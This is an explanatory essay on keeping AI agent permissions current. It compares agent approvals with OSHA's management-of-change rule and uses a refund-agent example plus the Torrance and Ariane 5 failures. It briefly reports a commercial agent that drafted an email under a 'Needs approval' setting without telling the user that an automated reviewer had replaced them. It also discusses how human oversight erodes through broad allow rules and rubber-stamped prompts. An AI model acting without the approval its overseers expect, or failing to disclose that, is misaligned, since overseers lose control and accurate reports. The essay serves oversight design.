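# Keeping AI Agent Permissions Up to Date: What Should Trigger a Review and Who Should Own It

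## How an agent's permissions are set and why they go out of date

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act. Besides answering a customer's question about a late parcel, as a chatbot can, an agent can look up the order, write to the courier and refund the customer. Organisations that deploy agents decide beforehand what each one may do and when a person must approve an action. They base that decision on what they know at the time about which model runs the agent, which tools it has, who uses it and who checks its work. These facts later change, but often nobody is required to revisit the decision. Hazardous industries do require such a review, through a process called management of change. For agents, it is still unsettled which changes should reopen an approval and who should be responsible for reopening it.

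### Agents, tools and permissions

The definition above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, divides an agent into a model that does the reasoning, tools that connect it to other systems, and instructions on how to behave. A tool is a function the model can call. Some tools only fetch information, for example by searching the order database, while others change something, for example by sending an email or issuing a refund. One agent can also be a tool for another.

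At a hypothetical company, a customer-service agent handles 2,000 refunds a month. It may pay up to $100 on its own, and people check 10% of its refunds. The agent's access to the refund tool is a permission, something it is technically able and allowed to do. The $100 figure is an approval limit, above which it must get a person's consent before acting. Permissions and approval limits together make up its autonomy boundary. OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", so somebody has to check later whether that condition has been met.

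Vendors keep the two ideas separate in their products. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, one setting determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network, and another determines when it must ask for approval (*Agent approvals & security*). The software around the model enforces such settings. Anthropic's documentation for its own coding agent, Claude Code, explains that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. So telling the refund agent in its instructions to stay under $100 doesn't guarantee that it will, whereas a refund tool can enforce the limit by holding any larger payment until a person releases it.

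An allow rule is a stored setting that lets an agent take a class of actions without asking again. A narrow rule might let a coding agent run a code formatter. A broad one might let it run any Python program, which is close to blanket permission because a Python program can do nearly anything on the machine. Broad rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands; 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) repeats the usual advice to limit each permission to the minimum the task needs. That minimum changes with the task, but an allow rule stays the same until someone edits it.

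### From asking every time to acting alone

In the most cautious setting, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls Manual, the agent asks before each action. A looser setting, which OpenAI labels "on-request" in Codex, lets the agent work freely inside a restricted area and has it ask before going outside. Both companies also offer a setting in which a second AI model decides whether to approve actions. In the least restrictive setting, the agent never stops to ask, and people have to read the logs to find out what it did. Business agents often combine these approaches. The refund agent, for example, acts alone below $100 and asks above it, and people review a sample of its work.

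*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes much the same scale by the user's role at each level. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for guidance, an approver who signs off on consequential actions, or an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency stop. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is.

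Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, show the same separation at ExxonMobil, where two deployed systems are allowed to do less than they technically could. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out open-ended repairs alone, but a person supervises it because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt downstream data systems. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because a sizing mistake can't be undone once the equipment is down the well. In both cases, the company based the limit on whether someone could verify the output and reverse a mistake. Zheng and colleagues expect permitted levels to move up or down as those conditions change.

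A permission setting does not always do what its name suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking the user and did not tell them that an automated reviewer had stood in for them. Anyone who had approved that deployment believing that a person would see every action was mistaken from the start.

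### Six assumptions behind every approval

Whoever sets a limit on an agent estimates, explicitly or not, how often it will go wrong, how much harm a mistake can do and how likely someone is to catch it. That estimate depends on six things: the model, the tools, the users, the data and systems within reach, the number of agents, and the people checking. Each can change while the written limit stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would account for some of these changes. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The certificate would apply only to a stated model, prompts, tools and environment, and a developer who changed any of them would have to renew it.

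The model is the most obvious of the six. A vendor can replace it, the company can rewrite its instructions, and an agent with lasting memory changes as its notes accumulate. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, put these changes in one class because each alters the part of the system that interprets what the user wants and selects actions. A new model may well be better on average, but the approval was based on tests and experience of the old one, and the new one may fail in different places.

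*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "tool-set drift" for the way agents tend to accumulate tools. For example, an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments. No new code is deployed, so reviews triggered only by software releases will miss the change. A provider can also change what an existing tool does without changing its name.

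An agent's user base changes when the tool spreads beyond the people it was meant for. Coding agents started with programmers, but by 2026 Anthropic was studying about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. An approval step that relies on the user to spot a bad command gives little protection if the user can't read the command.

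Changes to the data and systems an agent can reach, or to their state, can also make its permissions out of date. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that a firm has tested and authorised under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions while the model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same. Zhang and Zhang find the same effect in ordinary software work. When a coding agent moves from testing a change to publishing it, its next action becomes harder to undo, even though no component has changed.

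The number of agents matters because ten copies of an agent with a $100 limit can pay out ten times as much in a day as one copy can. Agents working together can also do more than any of them can alone. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, each specialist agent in ExxonMobil's data-repair system rates one level lower in capability than the assembled system. And when an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the original permission may be used by a sub-agent that nobody evaluated.

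The last of the six, the people checking, is probably the easiest to lose without noticing. Staff leave, volumes rise, or a manager reduces the sample they check. Sometimes a vendor's product update removes the human check. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started with an automated check instead of a person approving each action, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Anthropic had announced the change a week earlier, but teams that relied on the old default without setting it explicitly lost their human check.

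Most permission systems cannot connect a stored permission to any of these facts. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research designs for letting users set agent permissions and found only six that clearly let a user change or revoke one later. Two others updated their policies based on the user's past choices but gave no way to reverse the update. Commercial products did better, though not uniformly. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, old sessions regained their earlier file permissions when the user reopened them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, similarly concludes that an agent can keep a permission well after the consent for it has run out, and that usually nothing detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works in that survey deal with authority.

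### What usage data shows about drift

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how much supervision changes in practice, using data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which other firms use to build products on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all of that is software work. The API covers thousands of customers in many fields, but there the researchers could see only individual tool calls and could not link them into sessions. They sampled 998,481 of these calls.

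People who had used Claude Code more gave it full auto-approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety supervision. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

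The longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat from mid-January. The researchers attribute this partly to a user base that doubled by mid-February and partly to people returning from holiday to more tightly defined work.

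None of this required anyone to reopen an approval. A manager who had agreed to Claude Code because "the developer approves every command" could find a few months later that this was untrue in two out of five sessions, even though the policy on file hadn't changed. The limit would then be out of date because it allowed more than the manager had agreed to.

But the study also suggests that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, because the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. The researchers call this gap a "deployment overhang". Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The study also cites an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly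 five hours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate is based on how long the work would take a human, in a test with no real-world consequences, and the researchers warn against comparing it with minutes of running time. An overhang across all users also doesn't justify loosening a particular agent's permissions.

Still, a limit that is too tight also does harm, because people have to review many requests that they should almost always approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's later experiment, researchers replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case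 for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. If the refund agent's model improved a great deal and the cap stayed at $100, staff would spend their days approving $120 refunds and would be less likely to notice a fraudulent one.

The February figures are limited evidence. They come from one vendor, which sells the product and has an interest in people trusting it. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records by hand. Validation showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the finding that 73% of API tool calls had a person in the loop is an upper bound, although customers may run reviews further downstream that Anthropic can't see. The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September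 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such people may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. The study also predates the August change of default, so its auto-approval rates describe an earlier version of the product. The direction of the drift is more reliable than its size, but it is least reliable outside software, where output is harder to test.

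### The refund agent a year later

Within a year of its approval, the invented refund agent looks like this:

| | At approval | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The one the company approved | A replacement from the vendor |
| Tools for paying customers | Refunds | Refunds and account credit |
| Customers | Consumers | Consumers and businesses |
| Largest refund it can pay alone | $100 | $1,000 |
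| Share of refunds people check | 10% | 2% |
| Team that approved it | In place | Reorganised |

Together, these steps can greatly increase the losses from wrong refunds, even though each could have had a decent reason behind it. Business orders are larger, and months of clean samples make a 10% check look wasteful. Suppose that the volume stays at 2,000 refunds a month, that 1% are wrong, that each wrong refund is for the full amount the agent can pay alone, and that checkers recognise every error they look at. At approval, people catch two of the 20 wrong refunds each month, and the other 18 cost $1,800. A year later, with the new model making errors at the same rate, people catch an average of 0.4 a month and the rest cost $19,600, nearly eleven times as much.

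The agent can also issue account credit. The cap applies to refunds, so unless someone extended it to credit, the agent can issue credit for amounts it isn't allowed to refund in cash.

The smaller sample also makes a rise in errors harder to detect. At 10%, the company found an error about every two weeks, often enough to notice if the rate doubled after the model changed. At 2%, it finds one every two and a half months, and a doubling could go on for most of a year before anyone could distinguish it from chance. The team that knew about both the refund cap and the checks has been split up. Whoever raised the cap may have been relying on the 10% check, and whoever reduced the checks may have been thinking of $100 refunds.

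## What management of change requires in hazardous industry

The managers in the refund example each changed one thing, and nobody had to consider the changes together. In a US chemical plant, by contrast, managers must assess and authorise a change to a hazardous process before they make it, a duty known as management of change (MOC). The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), imposes this duty in paragraph (l) of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119). The regulation generally applies to sites that hold a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas or liquid in one place.

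### Why OSHA wrote the rule

After a gas release in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, OSHA investigated US plants that made or used the same chemical. It found that its standards mainly covered routine exposure, not the precautions that prevent a large release. It proposed a new rule in July 1990. Four months later, Congress required such a rule and listed written procedures for managing change among its minimum contents.

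In the preamble to its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA called managing change one of the most important parts of a safety programme because many of the incidents it had reviewed resulted from a change to the process. Its example was Flixborough, an English chemical works where an explosion killed 28 people in 1974. OSHA did not count such incidents in explaining the provision, so the preamble shows that changes can be dangerous but not how often they are.

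An industry group reminded OSHA of the agency's earlier finding that detailed engineering specifications tend to "freeze technology". OSHA therefore wrote a rule that lists what employers must consider but leaves them to decide how to build and run their plants. This makes the rule easier to adapt for AI agents than a technical code would be.

### What an employer must do before a change

An employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to any facilities that affect a hazardous process. OSHA's first draft of this requirement left out operating procedures. Air Products, a chemical company, objected that a revised procedure deserved the same scrutiny as a change to the piping, and OSHA agreed. For an AI agent, rewriting its instructions is equivalent to revising a procedure.

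The employer's procedures must cover five matters before any change goes ahead. If a plant wants to run a reactor hotter to increase output, for example, its engineers must set out the technical basis, which is why the change makes sense and why the equipment can withstand it. They must also assess the effect on safety and health, identify which operating procedures need to change, and decide how long the change needs to last and whose authorisation it requires. The regulation sets no minimum standard for any of these and doesn't specify who must sign.

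In non-binding guidance, OSHA suggests matching the effort of a review to the change. An authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. An operator may adjust pressure, temperature or flow within written operating limits, but running the process outside them counts as a change and requires a review. Alarm modifications and revisions to computer programs also count as changes, and a different throughput can too. In one questionnaire, OSHA asks whether a site has reviewed every change in throughput since May 1992, when the rule took effect.

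Before the process restarts, the employer must inform and train everyone whose work the change affects. Some companies wanted this to apply only to the people operating the process. OSHA refused, because maintenance workers or contractors who hadn't heard about a change could cause an accident by doing their jobs as they always had.

The employer must also update its operating procedures and safety information wherever the change affects them. The safety information is a written file on the chemicals, technology and equipment. It includes the safe upper and lower limits for the process, the consequences of going outside them, and the design basis for relief systems, which release excess pressure. These updates let the next person who proposes a change start from an accurate description of the plant.

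### Checking the finished work and reassessing the whole

An approved change can still be carried out incorrectly. OSHA also requires a pre-startup safety review when a modification is big enough to alter the safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design specifications, adequate procedures are in place, the change has met the MOC requirements, and the operators have finished their training.

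At least every five years, a team must also update and revalidate the process hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong in the process and what prevents it, to make sure it still matches the current process. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and must include someone with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. This review gives the plant a chance to catch changes that nobody reported, and changes that were reasonable one at a time but dangerous together, like the refund agent's higher cap and smaller sample. The employer must also certify every year that its operating procedures are current, and audit its compliance with the whole regulation at least every three years.

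### Replacement in kind

A plant could hardly operate if every new bolt needed an MOC review, so the rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Exxon proposed that wording during the consultation and pointed out that the term should not mean the same brand and model number. A replacement pump qualifies only if it meets the specification for the job, regardless of who made it.

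OSHA (2006) told a consultant that the MOC paragraph doesn't require a plant to keep a file proving to inspectors that a replacement was in kind. But the plant's equipment information must still cover every component, including replacements. So an inspector can find out what the plant installed, though not necessarily why someone thought it was equivalent. That's tolerable for a pump, because an engineer can compare it with the specification years later. It would be riskier for an AI model, because the vendor may have withdrawn the old version before anyone tries to compare the two.

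According to the same letter, MOC records on chemicals and equipment become part of the safety information and are kept for the life of the process. OSHA's reason is that people who join later need to know the original design and every change since. Records of changes to procedures need only be kept until the next revalidation of the hazard analysis. OSHA doesn't require a log of changes but recommends tracking them, preferably in a database.

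### Temporary and organisational changes

Temporary changes also have to go through the MOC procedure. OSHA warns that they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. It advises employers to set and monitor a time limit, and to use the MOC procedure to make sure that equipment and procedures return to their original state. If the refund company raised its agent's cap from $100 to $1,000 for the January returns season, it would follow this advice by recording the end date and the original cap.

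Organisational changes are less clear-cut, because the rule doesn't mention staffing, budgets or reorganisations. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo from OSHA's director of enforcement to its regional offices, explains that such changes need a review only if they alter, or could reasonably be expected to alter, the chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities of a hazardous process. If a plant cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the cut needs a review. So does a maintenance budget cut that leads to less frequent inspections. A change among head-office staff whose work doesn't involve operations or maintenance doesn't need one.

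After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates US chemical accidents, asked OSHA to write organisational change into the regulation itself. The CSB noted a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical companies assessed such changes in their MOC programmes. OSHA responded with the memo, which the CSB judged unacceptable in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). A memo is easier to reverse than a regulation, and the CSB feared that a company could challenge a penalty based on the memo by arguing that the regulation had never given fair warning.

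Under Fairfax's reading, cutting the refund checks from 10% to 2% would need a review because it changes an operating procedure. OSHA's training document *MOC System Design* lists a close industrial equivalent, which is a longer interval between inspections. However, splitting up the team that approved the agent might not trigger a review if its members had no part in the daily work. Yet they were the ones who knew that the $100 cap and the 10% sample depended on each other. A company that adapts the rule for agents would do better to follow the CSB and name organisational changes explicitly.

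### The rule applied to an agent

Suppose the vendor offers a new model for the refund agent, which can now also issue account credit. The elements of the rule carry over roughly as follows:

| Element of the OSHA rule | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Written procedures | A written requirement to review changes to the model, tools, instructions, limits, users or checks |
| Technical basis | Evidence that the new model behaves acceptably with the refund and credit tools, on cases like the company's own |
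| Effect on safety and health | An estimate of the losses from wrong payments at the current limits and rate of checking |
| Changes to operating procedures | New instructions for the agent and for the staff who check it |
| Time period | An end date for any trial or seasonal limit, with the setting to restore afterwards |
| Authorisation | Sign-off by a named role before the new model handles live payments |
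| Informing and training | A briefing for checkers, support staff and contractors on what the new model does differently |
| Updated safety information | A current record of the model version, tools, limits and checks |
| Pre-startup review | A check that the live set-up matches the tested one and that the refund tool still holds payments above the cap |
| Five-yearly revalidation | A periodic reassessment of the whole agent, including the combined effect of small changes |
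| Replacement in kind | Reinstalling the same model version, or renewing a credential with exactly the same access |

### Where the analogy breaks down

The exemption for replacement in kind depends on having a design specification. For a valve, it might give the material, pressure rating, temperature range and closing time. An engineer can measure all of these, and any valve that meets them should do the job. Nobody can yet write such a list for a language model. Vendors publish test scores, but two models with the same scores may respond differently to a customer who invents a refund policy and insists on it. The company can write its own acceptance tests, but these mainly check the cases it thought to include. A valve specification can also omit something that matters, but a model's would omit much more. A new model version should therefore count as a change by default, even if the vendor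 describes it as a straightforward upgrade. The exemption still suits parts that can be specified, such as servers and credentials.

An agent may also grant a refund on one run and refuse the same request on the next. A single successful test therefore proves little, and the technical basis for a change has to be a rate measured over many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent takes a particular wrong action in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester needs about 300 independent runs in which it never happens. For fewer than 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. The result holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

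AI agents can also change much faster than industrial processes. In its *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements in the Process Safety Management* (2026), a filing on the paperwork that the regulation creates, OSHA defends the five-year revalidation partly on the ground that many processes run for a long time "without change". An agent's instructions, tools or model can change every week, and most agents have existed for less than five years.

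In the filing, OSHA also estimates that MOC paperwork takes 18.3 hours a year at a small site with one hazardous process, and 54.9 hours per process at a large one. Spread over 52 weekly changes, that would be about 21 minutes per change at the small site and just over an hour at the large one. These estimates date back to the original rule and may be too low. When a trade association surveyed its members about hazard analyses, another part of the regulation, they reported spending an average of 32 days on the most complex ones, longer than OSHA assumes. If a company required a full review of every edit to an agent's instructions, reviewers would soon be tempted to sign off without reading.

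A plant's managers can hold back a new pump until the review is finished, but a company that rents a model over the internet may find that the vendor has already changed it, much as Anthropic changed Claude Code's default approval setting. Chemical plants face a partly similar problem with their suppliers. OSHA counts a change in raw materials as a change to the process and expects employers to have ways of detecting changes. A plant can test a delivery before using it, but a company using a hosted model can do the same only if the vendor lets it stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. Otherwise, the company may have to reduce the agent's permissions when it learns of the change and restore them after testing.

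The company may also be unable to find out what changed. OSHA requires employers to give the people who compile safety information or analyse hazards the information they need, even if it is a trade secret, though employers can require them to sign confidentiality agreements. This rule gives an AI vendor's customers no right to see how the vendor retrained a model, so their evidence has to come mostly from testing.

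Much of the method still applies despite these differences. A company can state in advance why a change is acceptable, set an end date for a temporary change, tell the people affected, and confirm that the live system is the one that passed the tests. It can also reassess the whole agent periodically, though it would need to do so far more often than every five years.

OSHA's use of operating limits may be the most useful part to borrow because it offers a way to handle weekly changes. Operators can make adjustments within the limits without a review, and relief systems protect the plant if they misjudge one. A payment tool that rejects payments over $100 provides similar protection whichever model uses it. The company could approve a range of routine edits in advance, provided the cap, the daily total and the human checks stay the same, and save full reviews for changes that alter those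 protections or give the agent new abilities. This works less well where harm is hard to cap, since a tool can limit the size of a refund much more easily than it can stop an agent from giving a customer bad advice.

### Whether management of change reduces accidents

Much of the case for management of change (MOC) comes from accident investigations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes failure to identify a safety-relevant change as a primary cause of many accidents, and European guidance from the 1990s attributed over 85% of reported major accidents partly to management system failures. These findings show how accidents happen, but they can't show how much MOC helps. Estimating that would also require data on how often plants with poor MOC procedures made changes without harm, and how often plants with good procedures had accidents.

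When OSHA issued the regulation, it projected that risk would fall by 80% in the sixth to tenth years, avoiding 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) compared that projection with the accident data then available. In the United States, 15,430 sites reported 1,970 accidents over the five years to June 1999, with no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries. European studies likewise found no significant fall in the rate of major accidents over the previous 10 to 20 years.

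The US result is weaker than it looks. The data begin two years after the rule took effect, so they would miss any early improvement and allow no comparison with the period before the rule. The sites also reported all five years at once, and if they had forgotten or lost track of older accidents, a real decline would be harder to see. But the deadlines for the first hazard analyses ran from 1994 to 1997, so a large benefit might have begun to appear in those years, and nearly 2,000 accidents should be enough to show a very large fall if the reporting was reliable.

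Rosenthal and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either management systems don't prevent accidents as well as their supporters believe, or the regulations failed to get companies to adopt effective ones. They favoured the second and suspected that many firms, perhaps most, had no effective system in operation. That may be right, but the accident figures fit both explanations, and the second is hard to disprove unless somebody defines "effective" before looking at the results. The figures also cover whole safety systems, of which MOC is only one part, so they can't show what MOC contributes. The evidence supports MOC as a sensible response to a known cause of accidents, but not OSHA's 80%, or any other figure, as an estimate of its effect.

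Part of the difficulty is that serious chemical accidents are rare. At the reported rate, an average site would have one about every 40 years, so its managers couldn't tell from their own record whether a new procedure had worked. Ordinary workplace injuries are much easier to study because the average site has about three a year. At 12 sites of one company, for example, the results of staff surveys on matters such as management's commitment to safety correlated closely with injury rates.

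For small errors, the refund company is in a better position than either. Its agent makes 2,000 payments a month, so the company could compare error rates before and after a model change, or review changes in one region and not in another. If it checked enough refunds, it could have a useful answer within months. It couldn't do the same for a single very large loss, such as a fraud that spreads across thousands of accounts, because years could pass without one whether or not the reviews were any good.

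## Writing down what an approval rests on

OSHA requires plants with hazardous processes to keep a file on their equipment, chemicals and safe limits, so engineers can check how a process is supposed to run before they change it. AI agents often have no such file. A manager may know which model runs the refund agent today, but can't tell whether it has changed since the company approved it unless somebody recorded the original model. The reasons for a limit also need to be recorded, such as the link between the agent's $100 cap and the 10% check. The 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, shows what can happen when people reuse an approval without a full list of the conditions it depended on.

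### The Torrance refinery explosion

The explosion happened in a unit that breaks heavy oil down into gasoline. According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), one side of the unit contained hydrocarbons and the other contained air, and the two had to stay apart. Exhaust gas from the air side passed through an electrostatic precipitator, a pollution control device that catches dust on charged plates. The device sparks in normal use, so hydrocarbons that reached it could explode.

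When the unit was on standby, ExxonMobil relied on two barriers. One was a plug of catalyst, the powder that drives the reaction, which was meant to build up on top of a closed valve. The other was steam, which operators fed into the reactor to keep its pressure higher than in a neighbouring distillation column, so hydrocarbons couldn't flow back out of the column.

In 2012, a power cut put the unit on standby, and the expander, a machine that recovers power from the exhaust gas, wouldn't restart. Engineers wanted to go inside to find out why. Company rules normally required them to seal the pipes with metal plates first, but fitting a plate at the inlet meant removing a section of pipe, which they considered more dangerous. So they wrote a variance, a temporary departure from normal procedure that management approves in writing.

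While drafting the variance, the engineers discussed the need for both the steam and the catalyst. In the final document, they required a closed valve but didn't mention the catalyst on top of it. They also set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour without supporting analysis. During the work, the flow was about 7,000 pounds an hour. The engineers compared pressure readings and concluded that catalyst had built up above the valve. The job was completed safely. They had checked the condition that mattered, but the next people to use the variance would not find that condition in it.

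On 16 February 2015, vibration in the expander put the unit back on standby, and the expander again failed to restart. Managers decided to reuse the 2012 variance. One of them took it to five others individually for approval. Nobody held a formal meeting on whether the variance was still valid, compared the unit's condition with 2012, or analysed whether the barriers would still work.

This time no plug formed, because the abrasive catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve. The valve had been in service for six years, although ExxonMobil's estimate of its wear assumed four or five. A leaking heat exchanger had also let lighter hydrocarbons into the column, which raised its pressure from about 4 pounds per square inch in 2012 to 9 or 10.

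On the morning of 18 February, workers came to fit a plate at the expander's outlet and found steam escaping from the open joint. It was coming through the worn valve, a sign that the catalyst plug was missing. A manager's notes from that morning include the question "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued. Operators cut the main steam flow from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500, still well above the written minimum, so that the workers could get near the joint. The reactor's pressure fell below the column's, and hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the valve towards the precipitator. Operators raised the steam again when gas alarms went off, but it was too late, and the precipitator exploded at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries they suffered while fleeing, and a large piece of debris hit scaffolding within a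 few feet of tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

### What a better variance would have changed

Replacing the steam figure with the actual flow from 2012 would have made no difference, because the 7,500 pounds an hour in 2015 would still have complied with a figure of 7,000. A similar flow did no harm in 2012 because there was catalyst on the valve and less pressure in the column. The CSB couldn't tell from the plant's data whether the steam had been an adequate barrier in 2012.

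The more important omission was the catalyst. If the engineers had written that the variance was valid only while pressure readings showed catalyst above the valve, the manager's question would have had a clear answer. The plant already had an instrument that could supply those readings, but managers didn't look at it while preparing for the 2015 job.

ExxonMobil also monitored the wrong things. It treated a closed valve as a sign that catalyst was present, and an adequate steam flow as a sign that the reactor's pressure was high enough. On the morning of the explosion, the valve was closed and the steam flow was above the minimum, yet both barriers failed. The CSB argues that the company should have measured the catalyst level and the pressure difference directly. A limit on the pressure difference would also have covered the leaking heat exchanger, even though nobody had foreseen that such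 a leak could be dangerous. But the plant would have needed better pressure sensors to apply that limit. The refund company could make a similar mistake by monitoring the setting that sends 10% of refunds to a checking queue. It should count the checks that people complete, because refunds can sit in a queue unread.

Better paperwork might not have been enough, because the managers already knew that the valve leaked and had other reasons to carry on. The unit would restart faster from standby than from a full shutdown, and the company believed that shutting down had hazards of its own. People in that position can find reasons to set aside a written condition. But they would have had to overrule it openly, whereas the 2012 variance seemed to permit what they were doing. One operator asked whether the steam flow shouldn't be much higher than 2,000 pounds an hour, and a supervisor answered that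 the engineers had looked at it. If the engineers had been required to write down a reason for each number, the operator could have pointed out that this one had none.

The CSB found that ExxonMobil had reused the variance without enough analysis to confirm that its assumptions still held. It advised companies to verify, before reusing a saved variance, that the conditions, activities and technical assumptions behind the first approval are still valid. It also recommended that a team meet to review each variance before managers see it. The team would include the author, a process engineer, an experienced hourly operator and a health and safety representative. If they couldn't agree, the decision would go to a higher level of management.

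ExxonMobil rewrote its standards along these lines, and the CSB closed the recommendation as acceptable in January 2021. The CSB based that decision on the revised documents, so it isn't evidence that the reviews work. The recommendation also doesn't require whoever writes a variance to list its assumptions, though a later team would struggle to check them without a list.

A similar omission helped destroy the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error if their values grew too large. To save computing capacity, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 5's flight path, one of the unprotected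 variables went out of range, and both guidance units shut down.

The board found no justification in the source code for the decision. It argued that a "declaration of limitation", a statement of the conditions under which the unit would work, would have exposed the mismatch. In *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, the board also tells engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and keep the code and its justification consistent.

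Investigators found both omissions in hindsight, and nobody knows how many unwritten assumptions never cause harm, so the two cases can't show how much risk a written record removes. But they show that experts can agree on a condition, rely on it and still fail to pass it on to the people who reuse their work.

### How much authority has no record

At Torrance there was at least a document to reread, but many agent permissions have none. When a user of Claude Code chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the software saves the tool's name and a pattern of commands to a settings file, according to Anthropic's documentation. This rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in that code repository. Users can add a comment when they approve a single action, but not when they save a rule. Someone who later finds a rule allowing any Python program can't tell from the rule who wanted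 it, what task it was for, or which model was running at the time.

Such rules are becoming more common. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had a shell rule, usually a broad one, in June 2026, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62% of users had run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or told it to stop asking about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

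These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. They count users, but a broad rule on a disposable test machine gives an agent much less power than the same rule on a laptop that holds production passwords. Some teams also keep their shared settings under version control, which shows who added each rule and when, and gives them a place to record why. Claude Code also ignores the broadest rules in the automatic mode that became the default for many users in August. But it leaves those rules in the file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a rule that someone wrote in May for one model could take effect in December under a different one.

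Sometimes an organisation has no record of an agent at all. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only about a fifth had a set process for retiring old ones. The survey was done for a vendor that sells control tools and benefits from alarming results, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

### What an approval record should contain

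An approval record is a written statement of what an agent may do, what that decision assumed, who is responsible for it and when it expires. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a short version, kept in a register, that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose written by the owner, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), written by practitioners, proposes an "agent card" that also covers the agent's tools, its level of autonomy, a risk assessment and evidence that it has only the access it needs. For auditors, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the scope of the agent's credentials and the versions of its policy, its model and the software around the model.

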